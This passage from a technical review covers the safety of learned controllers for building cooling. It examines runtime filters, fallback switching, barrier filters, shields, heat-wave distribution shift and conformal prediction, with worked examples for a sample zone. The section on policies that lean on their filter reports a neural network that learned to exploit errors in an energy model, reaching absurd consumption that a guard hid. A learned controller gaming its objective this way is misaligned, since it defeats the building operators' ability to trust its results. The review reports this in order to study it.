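Real buildings rarely allow either repair in full. An operator can't make the outdoor temperature reach 38 °C, and overheating occupied rooms would cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Experiments are more practical in an empty building, with electric heaters in place of people. These would show how the building behaves in its current condition, but that behaviour changes when filters clog, tenants move walls or, as in the Madrid house, people leave doors open.

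Measurements can show that a model has been accurate so far, but they can't prove a limit on its future error without further assumptions. The supplier should therefore state the error limit as an assumption in the operating envelope, for example that unmodelled heat never exceeds 0.5 kW. The proof then depends on this assumption, which the operator can test by comparing predicted and measured temperatures. A thermometer that resolves 0.1 °C can't detect an error of 0.02 °C in one step, so the comparison has to run for several hours, long enough for a persistent error of 0.5 kW to produce a difference of a degree or more.

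## Overriding unsafe commands during operation

A runtime filter is a small program that checks each of the policy's commands before the equipment carries it out, and replaces any that could take the plant out of its safe set. The supplier then proves that the filter keeps the plant in that set whatever the policy commands, which avoids much of the difficulty of a closed-loop proof.

This property is also easier to establish. To certify a policy, a supplier must show that the command it gives is safe in every safe state. For a filter, the supplier only has to show that each safe state has at least one command that keeps the plant in the safe set under every disturbance in the envelope. Control engineers call such a set robust controlled invariant. Ziadi and colleagues define this property in their work on the Moroccan site but try to certify the whole policy, which is why their calculation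 includes the network's Lipschitz constant. The proof for a filter would not need that constant, so the supplier could retrain the network without repeating the proof. It would still need an accurate model of the plant.

### Fixed limits on commands

The simplest filter clips every command to a fixed range, so a sensor error cannot push a command outside it. The Moroccan site used this kind of filter. Its heating and cooling ranges met at 23 °C, so the equipment never heated and cooled a zone at the same time.

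Limiting commands to a fixed range does little to control room temperature if the policy sets cooling power directly. When it is 35 °C outdoors, the example zone needs 4.75 kW of cooling to stay at 28 °C, so the filter would have to impose that as a minimum. The same minimum would cool the room towards 18 °C on a 25 °C day.

Fixed limits work better on setpoints, because the local control loop adjusts the cooling power to the conditions. If the cooling setpoint can never exceed 27 °C, the loop starts cooling above that temperature whatever the policy outputs. The Moroccan range allowed cooling setpoints up to 30 °C, so it did not enforce the 26 °C comfort limit. Even with a tighter range, the supplier must prove that the loop responds quickly enough and that the equipment has enough capacity.

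### Switching to a fallback controller

A design known as the Simplex architecture combines the learned controller with a fallback controller, which is simple and separately approved, and a switch that decides which of them runs the plant. At each step, the switch does the following:

1. It predicts the worst state that the plant could reach if the equipment carried out the policy's command.
2. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the command goes through.
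3. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over until the plant is well inside its safe set.

The supplier has to prove that the fallback controller keeps the plant safe when it takes over in any state within some recovery set, and that the switch always acts before the plant leaves this set.

In the example zone, the fallback controller can run the cooling at full power. When it is 35 °C outdoors and 28 °C in the room, the unit then removes 1.25 kW more heat than the room gains. This cools the room by about 0.16 °C in 15 minutes, so full cooling can keep the room within the limit from any starting temperature up to 28 °C. Suppose the room is at 27.6 °C and the policy commands no cooling. The room would gain 4.85 kW of heat and reach 28.2 °C by the next step. The switch rejects the command, and full cooling brings the room down to about 27.5 °C.

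If the policy regained control as soon as its next command looked safe, the two controllers could alternate every quarter of an hour and wear out the compressor. Waiting until the temperature fell to a lower threshold, such as 27 °C, before returning control would prevent this. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters intervene either fully or not at all, and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how this decision is made.

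Most buildings already have a controller that could serve as the fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane on the chillers of a university and a mixed-use complex. The team modified each building management system so that it could switch safely between its normal rules and the learned controller's recommendations. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller handed control back to these rules whenever it had no safe action. However, the normal rules also broke some of the team's limits, partly because those limits were too tight. An operator should therefore test a familiar controller against the same safe set before relying on it as a fallback.

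### Finding the nearest safe command

Full cooling is more than the room at 27.6 °C needs. A barrier filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy requested. With the barrier function h = 28 − T, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose Q to minimise (Q − Q_policy)²

subject to h(T_next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(T)

With α = 1, this becomes:

27.6 + 0.125 · (4.85 − Q) ≤ 28, so Q ≥ 1.65 kW

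The filter raises the policy's command from zero to 1.65 kW. It would leave a 3 kW command unchanged. With α = 0.5, the room's temperature may use up only half of its remaining 0.4 °C margin in one step, so the filter would require 3.25 kW.

These figures assume a perfect prediction. If the room may end up 0.1 °C warmer than the model predicts, the filter has to aim for 27.9 °C, which takes 2.45 kW.

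After either correction, the room could be at 28 °C when the next step begins. A safe command would then need 4.75 kW without the margin or 5.55 kW with it. The unit can deliver 6 kW, so a safe command exists either way. The same reasoning applies at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility, meaning that if the filter has a safe command now, it will always have one. A filter without this property can choose a safe command at each step and still reach a state where none exists.

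The margin uses cooling capacity. Cancelling a 0.1 °C error in every step takes 0.8 kW, and the zone has that much to spare only when the outdoor temperature is 36.2 °C or lower. Without model error, the limit was 38.4 °C.

Models of real buildings may need larger margins. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted the model for their predictive controller to two weeks of simulated operation. Its typical error was 0.14 °C over those weeks and 0.25 °C over the next two. The model ran without correction throughout each period, so its error over a single 15-minute step could be much smaller. But a guarantee has to cover the largest error, not the typical one. A margin of 0.25 °C per step would require 2 kW of spare capacity in the example zone, which has only 1.25 kW when it is 35 °C outdoors.

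When no command meets the condition, the optimisation problem has no solution, but the equipment still needs a command. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem for barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which a filter keeps the plant safe but stops it from doing its job. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) handles infeasibility by letting the filter violate its condition at a high penalty. The equipment then receives the least bad command, but the guarantee no longer holds. An operator should ask whether a filter allows such violations and have the software log each one.

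### Looking beyond the next step

Checking only the next step is not enough if a command restricts what the equipment can do later. Suppose the compressor must stay off for 30 minutes after each stop. It is running, the room is at 27.3 °C and the policy commands the compressor to stop. The barrier filter predicts 27.9 °C at the next step and accepts the command. Fifteen minutes later, the compressor still can't start, and the room warms to 28.5 °C. The filter predicted both temperatures correctly but accepted a command that left no safe choice afterwards.

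Over the whole lockout, the room gains about 1.2 °C. The safe set therefore has to include the compressor's clock as well as the temperature:

| Compressor at 35 °C outdoors | Highest safe room temperature |
|---|---|
| Running, or free to start | 28 °C |
| Off, with 15 minutes of lockout left | 27.38 °C |
| Stopping now, with 30 minutes of lockout ahead | 26.75 °C |

A filter that checks the next state against this table only needs to look one step ahead, because the table already accounts for the rest of the lockout. At 27.3 °C, the filter would keep the compressor running.

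Such a table is hard to calculate for a large plant. A predictive filter plans ahead during operation instead:

1. It takes the policy's command as the first step of a plan.
2. It searches for later commands that respect the temperature limit and the lockout.
3. It requires the plan to end in a state from which a fallback controller can hold the limit indefinitely.
4. If it finds such a plan, it sends the policy's command. Otherwise, it looks for a valid plan whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's.

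For the example zone, the plan can end as soon as the room is at or below 28 °C and the compressor is free to start, because full cooling can keep the room within the limit from there. This end condition provides recursive feasibility. If the filter has a valid plan at noon, at 12:15 it can follow the rest of that plan and add one step of the fallback controller at the end. It can store this extended plan and use it if a new search takes too long or finds no valid plan.

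The argument depends on the plant reaching the predicted state. If the model has errors, the filter must plan for a range of temperatures that widens with each step, and the whole range must stay below the limit. A long plan can therefore leave the policy with little freedom.

### Computing a shield in advance

A shield stores the permitted commands for every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes one from a written safety rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states. For the compressor, the procedure would be:

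1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a small program that remembers as much of the past as the rule requires. Here it records how long the compressor has been off.
2. Divide the room temperatures into cells, and list every cell that could follow from each cell under each command.
3. Mark all states that break the rule.
4. Mark every state in which each available command could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until no new marks appear.
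5. In the remaining states, disable the commands that could lead to a marked state.

The procedure builds the shield so that every unmarked state keeps at least one safe command, which ensures recursive feasibility. The supplier has to prove that the simplified model includes everything the real plant could do.

Dividing the temperature into cells makes the shield more cautious, because it must treat each room as being at the warmest temperature in its cell. With cells 0.1 °C wide, it would let the compressor stop only up to 26.6 °C, although stopping at 26.75 °C would be safe.

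The shield for the example zone is small, with 240 states made from 80 temperature cells between 20 and 28 °C and three compressor conditions. Eight such zones would have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of temperatures, because of the same exponential growth that limits closed-loop proofs. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that tools for building such simplified models automatically often took hours, even for plants with four variables. It replaced the table with a formula that covers infinitely many states.

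A shield can also limit the probability of breaking the rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimise this probability. Its shield accepts a command only if the backup policy could keep the remaining risk below a small limit for that step. If an operator allows a 1 per cent risk per day, the limit for each of the 96 steps is about 0.01 per cent. The guarantee covers all of training only if the designer knows the exact probability of every transition, which nobody does for an occupied building. The method can also estimate these probabilities from data, but the guarantee then becomes statistical.

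### Evidence from buildings

Published tests show that filters can work alongside large energy savings, but also that "safety" does not always mean the safety of the people in the room. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bedroom in a research apartment in Switzerland. The filter enforces an energy budget that a grid operator sets for up to ten hours. Every 15 minutes, it divides the remaining energy by the remaining time to find the average valve opening the budget allows. It then caps the policy's command at this average plus a small tolerance, which shrinks towards the end of the period and is larger when electricity is cheap or the room is close to its comfort limits.

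Closing the valve always stays within the budget, so a safe command is available at every step. The cap is exact only if the tolerance reaches zero by the last step. The filter also handles requests to use more energy than usual, and for these a safe command may not always exist. Suppose the valve must be 90 per cent open on average for four steps, and the tolerance is 20 per cent. The filter could accept openings of 72 and 77 per cent in the first two steps. The valve would then have to be 106 per cent open for the last two to catch up.

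In a one-month simulation, Jüni and colleagues obtained these results:

| Controller | Comfort violations (degree-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple on/off rule | 97.1 | 134.6 | 40.75 |
| Learned policy, no grid requests | 75.6 | 68.0 | 21.41 |
| Learned policy, grid requests, no filter | 100.6 | 63.7 | 18.07 |
| The same with the filter | 103.6 | 69.0 | 19.42 |

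The filter increased energy use by 8 per cent and cost by 7 per cent, although the controller still used about half as much energy as the on/off rule. Comfort violations rose by 3 per cent and were slightly worse than under that rule. This is consistent with the filter's design, which protects the grid operator's budget but doesn't enforce a room temperature.

Wang tested a barrier filter on two simulated buildings, also with 15-minute steps. A second program, the runtime guard, then adjusted the filtered command. It kept commands within the range seen in earlier safe operation and blocked combinations of actuator settings that make no physical sense. When the controller was a neural network trained to imitate recorded commands, the guard made up 85 per cent of the total size of the corrections.

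The two layers together made the learned policies' predicted comfort violations worse. With the corrections, the average violation rose from 0.035 to 0.050 for the imitating network, and from 0.028 to 0.159 for a network trained to need fewer corrections. The rule-based controller improved from 0.736 to 0.302, and it was the only one whose commands the guard left unchanged. The learned policies probably got worse because the guard sometimes moved a command that the barrier filter had made safe back towards an unsafe value. A supplier should therefore apply the proven filter last, or check the command again after every other adjustment.

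### Safeguards for chillers and data centres

The trials by Luo and colleagues used an algorithm similar to one that Google had used to cool its data centres. Every five minutes, the controller generated 100,000 candidate commands that satisfied 59 fixed limits. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use of each candidate and its effect on 24 operating limits, which applied to sensor readings. The controller rejected a candidate if

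average prediction + α · (disagreement between the networks) > limit

and normally chose the remaining candidate with the lowest energy use, with an allowance for the networks' disagreement. Here α sets how cautious the controller is. The building management system ran its own safety checks afterwards and could still change the command.

The 59 fixed limits always held. The 24 operating limits held only if the predictions were accurate, and the team said it could not guarantee them. In practice, the controller met them about as often as the normal rules did, and used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Sometimes the fixed limits conflicted and no command satisfied them all. The engineers then had to work out with the building's manager which were necessary. An operator can find such conflicts before installation by checking that every state in the envelope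 has at least one permitted command.

In data centres, the filter has to keep servers from overheating. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a safety layer that uses a thermodynamic model and, like a barrier filter, solves a quadratic program. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first imitated existing operation and then had its unsafe commands corrected. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers trained with penalties, and still saved substantial power. The review also warns that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

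*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of safety or operating limits. This is better evidence than an often-quoted 40 per cent saving at Google, which critics faulted for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). But 2,000 hours is less than three months, and a record without violations doesn't show what the controller would do in conditions it never encountered.

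Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy in a simulator, which avoids unsafe temperatures in the data center during learning. The finished policy's commands still need to be checked.

### Dependence on models and sensors

A filter can only be as reliable as its model and measurements. Suppose the thermometer in the example zone reads 0.5 °C too low. It shows 27.6 °C when the room is at 28.1 °C, so the filter sends 1.65 kW and the room warms to about 28.5 °C. The fallback controller would make the same mistake if it used the same thermometer.

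Luo and colleagues found this kind of drift in their trials. When only one chiller was running, its outlet sensor and the sensor in the shared pipe should have shown nearly the same temperature, but their readings drifted apart until somebody recalibrated them. The team's learned controller compensated for some of these errors. A filter with fixed thresholds can't adapt this way, so it should compare sensors that ought to agree and use the warmer reading when they differ.

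A filter's safety proof depends on a model, but so does a closed-loop proof for an unfiltered policy, and the filter's proof concerns simpler software. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid the model by training the filter. The training reward penalises violations and large changes to commands, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves a command almost unchanged. These terms trade safety against leaving commands unchanged, so training alone provides no hard limit, and somebody still has to verify the finished filter.

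### Policies that lean on their filter

A filter can hide a bad policy. If the policy keeps requesting unsafe commands and the filter corrects them, the building's record shows no violations. A sound filter still works in this case, but nothing else protects the building if a sensor fails or a technician bypasses the filter.

Wang measures violations before and after the corrections, records how much each layer changes the command, and repeats the test with the guard off. In one test with the guard off, a network used 2.6 million kWh in a simulated day, compared with 586 kWh with the guard on. No building of this kind could use that much energy. The network had learned to exploit errors in a model that predicted energy use, and the guard had hidden the problem. Tests without the guard should be run in a simulator, where the commands cannot harm anyone.

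Training can also reduce this reliance by limiting the average size of the filter's corrections. For Wang's larger network, this cut the total correction from 0.590 to 0.229, but the average comfort violation rose from 0.10 to 0.24 °C. Fewer corrections alone don't prove that a policy has become safer. The average size also doesn't distinguish a few large overrides from many small ones, so an operator should ask for the share of steps with an override as well.

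### The energy cost of overrides

Frequent overrides can cancel the savings that justified the learned controller. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a policy that saves energy by letting rooms overheat must lose those savings when overrides keep the rooms cool. In the Brussels study, controllers that treated comfort as a hard limit used 7 to 33 per cent more energy than those with the largest of the twelve penalty weights. Liebeskind and colleagues also found that the energy needed to avoid each further degree-hour of violation grew about a hundredfold as the weight increased.

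The rest of the performance loss depends on the filter's design. If a cautious filter held the example room at 27 °C when it is 35 °C outdoors, cooling would take 5 kW, about 5 per cent more than at 28 °C. Acting early can avoid larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a filter to account for future corrections, which cut the total cost of corrections by about half compared with a conventional barrier filter. The test involved avoiding collisions, so the result may not carry over to buildings, where acting early would mean starting to cool before the hottest hours.

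To find out whether the learned controller is worthwhile, an operator should compare how much energy the whole filtered system uses with how much the fallback controller uses alone, at the same temperature limit. The comparison should include hot weeks. At one of the two sites that Luo and colleagues studied, savings were smaller in hot weather and at high cooling loads, when the chillers ran close to full capacity and had less room for optimisation.

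## Heat waves and other conditions absent from the training data

Closed-loop proofs and runtime filters guarantee safety only within an operating envelope, and a heat wave can push a building outside it. Distribution shift, a difference between training and operating conditions, can affect the policy's inputs, the building's response to commands, or both. A heat wave can also coincide with a power cut.

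### What a heat wave changes

A policy trained on outdoor temperatures of up to 36 °C will still return a command at 42 °C, but its training did not test whether that command is sensible. The outputs of many networks continue in a straight line beyond the training range. Suppose that, to save energy, a network learned to raise the cooling setpoint from 24 to 25.8 °C as the outdoor temperature rises from 30 to 36 °C. It would command 27.6 °C at 42 °C if its output stayed on the same line. An assessor can find this fault before installation, because a verifier can check commands for outdoor temperatures well above those in the training data.

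The building may also respond differently to the same command. Cooling capacity falls as the outdoor air gets hotter, more people may gather in a cooled room, and somebody may open a window. If an open window doubled the example zone's heat loss coefficient to 0.5 kW/K, full cooling could hold 28 °C only up to 34.2 °C outdoors, instead of 38.4 °C. At 35 °C outdoors, the room could then overheat while the policy's inputs all looked normal.

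Heat and power cuts can have a common cause. *Uncovering cooling center usage as an adaptation strategy for hurricane-blackout-heat compound hazards* (2025) examines the period after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and describes how outages after major hurricanes leave people without air conditioning in extreme heat. Suppose 2 per cent of days are very hot and a site loses power on 0.1 per cent of days. The two would coincide about once in 137 years if they were independent, and about once in 14 years if very hot days made a power cut ten times as likely as usual. Several years of training data could easily contain both events but never on the same day.

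Which guarantees survive depends on the change:

| Guarantee | Hotter than the training data | Weaker cooling or an open window | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on commands | Holds | Holds | Holds, but the equipment is off |
| Verified claim about the policy's commands | Holds if the verified range is wide enough | Holds | Holds, but the equipment is off |
| Closed-loop proof or runtime filter | Holds up to the edge of the envelope | Holds only if the envelope allows for the change | Fails unless the envelope includes power cuts |
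| Failure rate estimated in ordinary weather | No longer valid | No longer valid | No longer valid |

### The example zone at 42 °C

At a constant 42 °C outdoors, the cooling unit in the example zone can remove 5.2 kW. People and appliances give off 3 kW, so the room stops warming only when the heat flowing in from outside has fallen to 2.2 kW. This happens at 42 − 2.2 / 0.25 = 33.2 °C. Until then, the temperature follows

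T(t) = 33.2 − (33.2 − T₀) · e^(−t/8)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, t is the time in hours and 8 hours is the zone's time constant, C / U. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the same curve for any first-order process, which completes 63.2 per cent of its change within one time constant. The room passes 28 °C after

t = 8 · ln((33.2 − T₀) / (33.2 − 28))

This is 2.6 hours for a room that starts at 26 °C and 6.8 hours for one pre-cooled to 21 °C. Since the room passes its limit even at full cooling, nobody can certify that a policy will hold 28 °C if it controls only the cooling unit. The time available is shorter if something else goes wrong:

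| Conditions at 42 °C outdoors | Time to 28 °C from 26 °C | Time to 28 °C from 21 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooling | 2.6 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Gains of 3.5 kW and 10 per cent less cooling capacity | 1.6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Power cut, with 1 kW of gains remaining | 0.8 hours | 2.6 hours |

A supplier can still certify weaker claims. For example, with full cooling and the original gains, a room that starts at or below 26 °C stays below 31 °C, Health Canada's critical threshold, for more than nine hours. Staff then know how long they have to move people out.

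The supplier can also certify an early warning. If forecasts are never more than 2 °C too low, software that alerts staff whenever the forecast exceeds 36.4 °C will catch every case in which the outdoor temperature passes 38.4 °C. The alert has to come early enough to leave time for pre-cooling. If the unit's capacity keeps rising along the same line in cooler air, cooling the room from 26 to 21 °C takes 3.8 hours when it is 28 °C outdoors and 9.1 hours when it is 32 °C.

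*MuFlex* (2025) reports that a learned controller pre-cooled four simulated buildings on a July day to stay below a power limit. Compared with an ordinary controller, it raised demand for much of the time before 13:00 and lowered it during peak hours. The ordinary controller exceeded the limit between 14:15 and 17:00. But a supplier can't assume that a learned controller will do the same in weather absent from its training data. A fixed rule that triggers pre-cooling is easier to certify.

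Orderly load priority means deciding in advance what to switch off first, in a list that software can follow exactly. If staff or software switch off 1.3 kW of appliances in the example zone, the gains fall to 1.7 kW and full cooling can hold 28 °C even at 42 °C outdoors. If four such zones instead share a chiller that delivers 20.8 kW in that heat, and each zone needs 6.5 kW to stay at 28 °C, the chiller can hold three of them at that temperature with 1.3 kW to spare. The spare capacity is roughly enough to remove the body heat of a dozen people, so the occupants of the fourth zone could move into the other three.

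A constant 42 °C is harsher than most heat waves, in which the nights are cooler. If the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between 28 and 42 °C each day and the unit runs at full power day and night, the room peaks at about 27.4 °C. If the nights cool only to 30 °C, the room peaks at about 28.2 °C. A two-degree difference in the overnight low can therefore determine whether a certificate is possible, even if the afternoon peak is the same.

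### Training against a range of models

A closed-loop proof covers the worst disturbance in the operating envelope. Distributionally robust training applies a similar idea to probabilities. The designer starts with a nominal model, P⁰, which gives the probability of each next state. An uncertainty ball around P⁰ contains all models within a chosen distance ρ, and training maximises the expected reward under the worst model in the ball.

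Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, used two kinds of ball for buildings in which a separate policy controls each zone. With total variation, no event's probability may differ from its nominal value by more than ρ. With ρ-contamination, the nominal model applies with probability 1 − ρ and any other distribution ν may apply the rest of the time:

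P = (1 − ρ) · P⁰ + ρ · ν

The team proved that if the real environment lies in the ball, the expected total reward is at least as high as the worst-case value. The guarantee covers average energy use and comfort, so it doesn't ensure that any particular room stays below 28 °C. It also applies to the exact worst-case value, which training can only approximate.

A heat wave is unlikely to lie in the total variation ball around the nominal model. Suppose the nominal model assigns probability 1 to a next outdoor temperature of 36 °C, but in the heat wave the temperature is 42 °C. The total variation distance is then 1. It would also be 1 if the temperature were 36.1 °C, because this distance compares probabilities and ignores how far apart the temperatures are. Since 1 is the largest possible distance, a ball large enough to include the heat wave would include every other model.

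There may also be a problem with the formulas used for training. For ρ-contamination, the team calculates the value of a command as

r + γ · (1 − ρ) · (expected future value)

Multiplying the future value by 1 − ρ is correct only if the worst possible state has a value of zero. In the building task, every reward is zero or negative, so zero is the best possible value. Unless the team shifted the rewards before training, the multiplication raises a negative future value above its value under the nominal model. The lower bound would then not apply to the trained policies, although their test results would still be valid.

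Qu and colleagues ran those tests in SustainGym, a set of simulated control tasks. They trained on days 1 to 200 of weather from Tucson, Arizona, with a command every five minutes. Their hardest test used 50 days of New York weather from a different period. A score of 1 would mean no energy use and no deviation from the target temperatures. The rows show three ways of combining the zone policies' value estimates during training:

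| Method | Ordinary training | Robust, total variation | Robust, ρ-contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.551 |
| QMIX | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.682 |

Robust training improved the average score in every row. With VDN, however, an earlier robust method scored 0.624, almost the same as the new one. For a different test period in Tucson, days 400 to 600, total variation raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.05. If the day numbering continues from one year to the next, this period runs from early February to late August and mostly repeats the seasons used for training.

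The shift from Tucson to New York is also mostly towards cooler weather, so it does not resemble a heat wave. The team chose ρ by testing policies on weather from Tampa and Honolulu, but an operator preparing for unprecedented heat has no such data. In a test on the video game StarCraft II, performance improved as ρ increased, then fell because the policies became too cautious.

### Varying the simulated building

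Domain randomisation changes the simulator from one training run to the next, so that the policy has to work in many versions of the plant. Manjavacas and colleagues used a simple form of it by varying the weather and the occupants' settings. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) varies 25 properties of a heated zone, including its insulation, its heat pump and the gains of its local control loop. The paper's controller, NOMAD-RL, is not given these values but can infer how the zone behaves from a memory of past measurements. It adjusts only the thermostat setpoint.

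The comparison used a penalty that combined energy, discomfort and time at full power. In the zone that an ordinary learned policy had trained on, NOMAD-RL's penalty was 8.7 per cent higher than that policy's. In a zone with different properties, it was 51.4 per cent lower than the same policy's and 60.1 per cent lower than a constant setpoint's, but 46.6 per cent higher than that of model predictive control with an exact model of the zone. In a building with three connected zones, the gap to predictive control was 14.5 per cent.

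These are large improvements, but all of them come from simulation, and domain randomisation gives no guarantee for zones outside the training range. Even within that range, it improves the average result without limiting the worst one. The method that chose the training zones also favoured those in which the policy already performed well. It penalised zones that a simple controller could not keep comfortable and zones whose equipment spent too long at full power. These penalties exclude unrealistic buildings, but a heat wave has the same effects on a real one.

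### Transfer between seasons and cities

A policy may cope better with new weather if it can use a good prediction of how the building will respond. In *ADAPT*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict indoor conditions over the next few control steps. They penalised predictions that violated a heat balance similar to the one for the example zone, whose coefficients the network learned from data. A separate learned policy then used the predictions to choose commands.

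The team tested ADAPT on a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China. When they trained the prediction network on winter data and tested it on summer data, its typical error in predicting room temperature was 6.8 per cent of the average temperature. Without the heat balance, the error was 9.6 per cent, and two other types of prediction model had errors of 34 and 38 per cent. Putting too much weight on the heat balance made the predictions worse.

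If the team calculated these percentages in degrees Celsius, an error of 6.8 per cent in a room at 25 °C is 1.7 °C, in predictions only 15 minutes ahead. That would be far too large for a runtime filter, because when it is 35 °C outdoors, the example zone's spare capacity can correct only about 0.16 °C in that time.

Yang and colleagues report that ADAPT reduced energy use by 7.3 per cent and discomfort by 30.2 per cent compared with the strongest competing controller, in tests under the same conditions as the training. They also tested ADAPT after moving it between summer and winter and, for a simulated data centre, between Stockholm and Arizona. It balanced energy and temperature better than the other prediction models did, but like the earlier figures, this result only compares performance and does not guarantee that the temperature will stay within a set limit.

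In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) transferred policies between London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore. The policies chose heating and cooling setpoints and the ventilation rate every half hour. The policy trained in Beijing, which has cold winters and hot summers, beat the simulator's default settings in all the other cities, and it matched or beat the locally trained policies in Hong Kong and Singapore. Most of the others also transferred well, but the policy from Singapore did not, probably because the weather there hardly changes all year. A policy trained only on mild summers could likewise do poorly in a heat wave.

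The default settings were easy to beat. In New York, Beijing and Hong Kong, they turned on cooling only when the indoor temperature reached about 37 °C, and in London and Singapore they never turned it on. The simulator also assumes unlimited cooling capacity, so the study can't show what happens when a cooling unit is too small for the weather.

None of these studies reports results for a recorded heat wave. Yu and colleagues tested on actual past weather instead of typical-year files, but they report monthly and longer averages, which can hide a few dangerous days. *STEMS* (2025) comes closer by simulating power cuts on days when the temperature reached 30 °C. Its learned controller left 59.4 per cent of energy demand unserved, compared with 60.1 to 81.3 per cent for six other methods, and still had a safety violation rate of 0.113. However, 30 °C is low for a heat wave, and only 1.8 per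 cent of days in the study's Vermont data reached it. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists building control that protects people in extreme heat as a topic for further research.

### Prediction ranges that hold with a stated probability

A warning system needs to know how far its temperature predictions could be wrong. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The designer collects n predictions on data that the model was not trained on, sorts their errors by size, and takes the error at position

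k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.4 °C, each new range extends 0.4 °C above and below the prediction, and

P(the actual temperature lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the range will then be wide. It requires exchangeability, which means that when the new error is ranked among the old ones, it is equally likely to take any position. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so if heat waves make up 2 per cent of hours, the range could miss the temperature in all of those hours and still be right 95 per cent of the time.

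Exchangeability fails in a heat wave because the errors become systematically larger. Suppose a model predicts the example room's temperature one hour ahead and assumes that the cooling unit always delivers 6 kW. At 42 °C outdoors, the unit delivers 0.8 kW less, which leaves the room nearly 0.4 °C warmer than predicted. If the usual errors are as often positive as negative, almost half of the actual temperatures would fall outside the predicted range, instead of 5 per cent.

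Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the inputs. It gives more influence to past errors from conditions like the expected ones, with the weight

w(x) = (probability of input x in operation) / (probability of x in the old data)

Suppose hot hours make up 2 per cent of the old data and 40 per cent of the coming week. Each hot hour then has a weight of 40/2, or 20, and each other hour has a weight of 60/98, or about 0.61. The method also counts the new hour, whose error is still unknown, and treats that error as unlimited. With 99 old errors, a new hot hour carries about 17 per cent of the total weight, which is more than the permitted 5 per cent, so the range becomes unlimited too. A finite range would require about 380 old errors, roughly eight of them from hot hours. If the old data contain no hours at 42 °C, calculating the weight for such an hour would require dividing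 by zero.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate when there are many inputs, and that this has held back practical use. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for uncertainty in the weights and produce ranges that widen as the shift becomes stronger. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), weighting handles covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. Weighting is not enough when someone opens a window, because the same input then leads to a different distribution of outcomes.

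The adaptive version reacts to misses after they occur. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) attributes it to Gibbs and Candès, and notes that it does not rely on exchangeability. After each prediction, it updates the miss rate that it uses to calculate the next range:

α_next = α_now + η · (0.05 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the actual temperature fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast α adjusts. Repeated misses lower α, which widens the range. In the long run, about 5 per cent of the ranges miss, no matter how the weather changes.

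That guarantee takes too long to become useful in a heat wave. If α starts at 0.05 and η is 0.01, the share of misses over N predictions is at most 0.05 + 0.96 / (0.01 · N). For hourly predictions, this bound is about 6 per cent over a year, but over four days it exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. A larger η makes the bound useful sooner, but can make the range jump between very narrow and unlimited. Even a correction after a single miss may come too late, since the example room takes only 2.6 hours to pass its limit.

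### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

If a policy can't be trusted in unfamiliar weather, the controller can try to recognise such weather and switch to a fallback. The simplest detector checks whether each input lies within its range in the training data, so it misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, 34 °C may be common in the afternoon, but the data may contain no night that hot.

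A Gaussian process can detect such combinations. This type of model predicts an average and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the training data. With a single exact record at distance d and a common choice of formula, the remaining share of the original variance is

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the record loses its relevance. Suppose the record is at 36 °C outdoors. With ℓ = 3 °C, the model is 98 per cent as uncertain at 42 °C as it would be without any data. With ℓ = 20 °C, the figure is only 9 per cent, so 42 °C would look familiar. The detector therefore depends on a setting that ordinary weather may not reveal.

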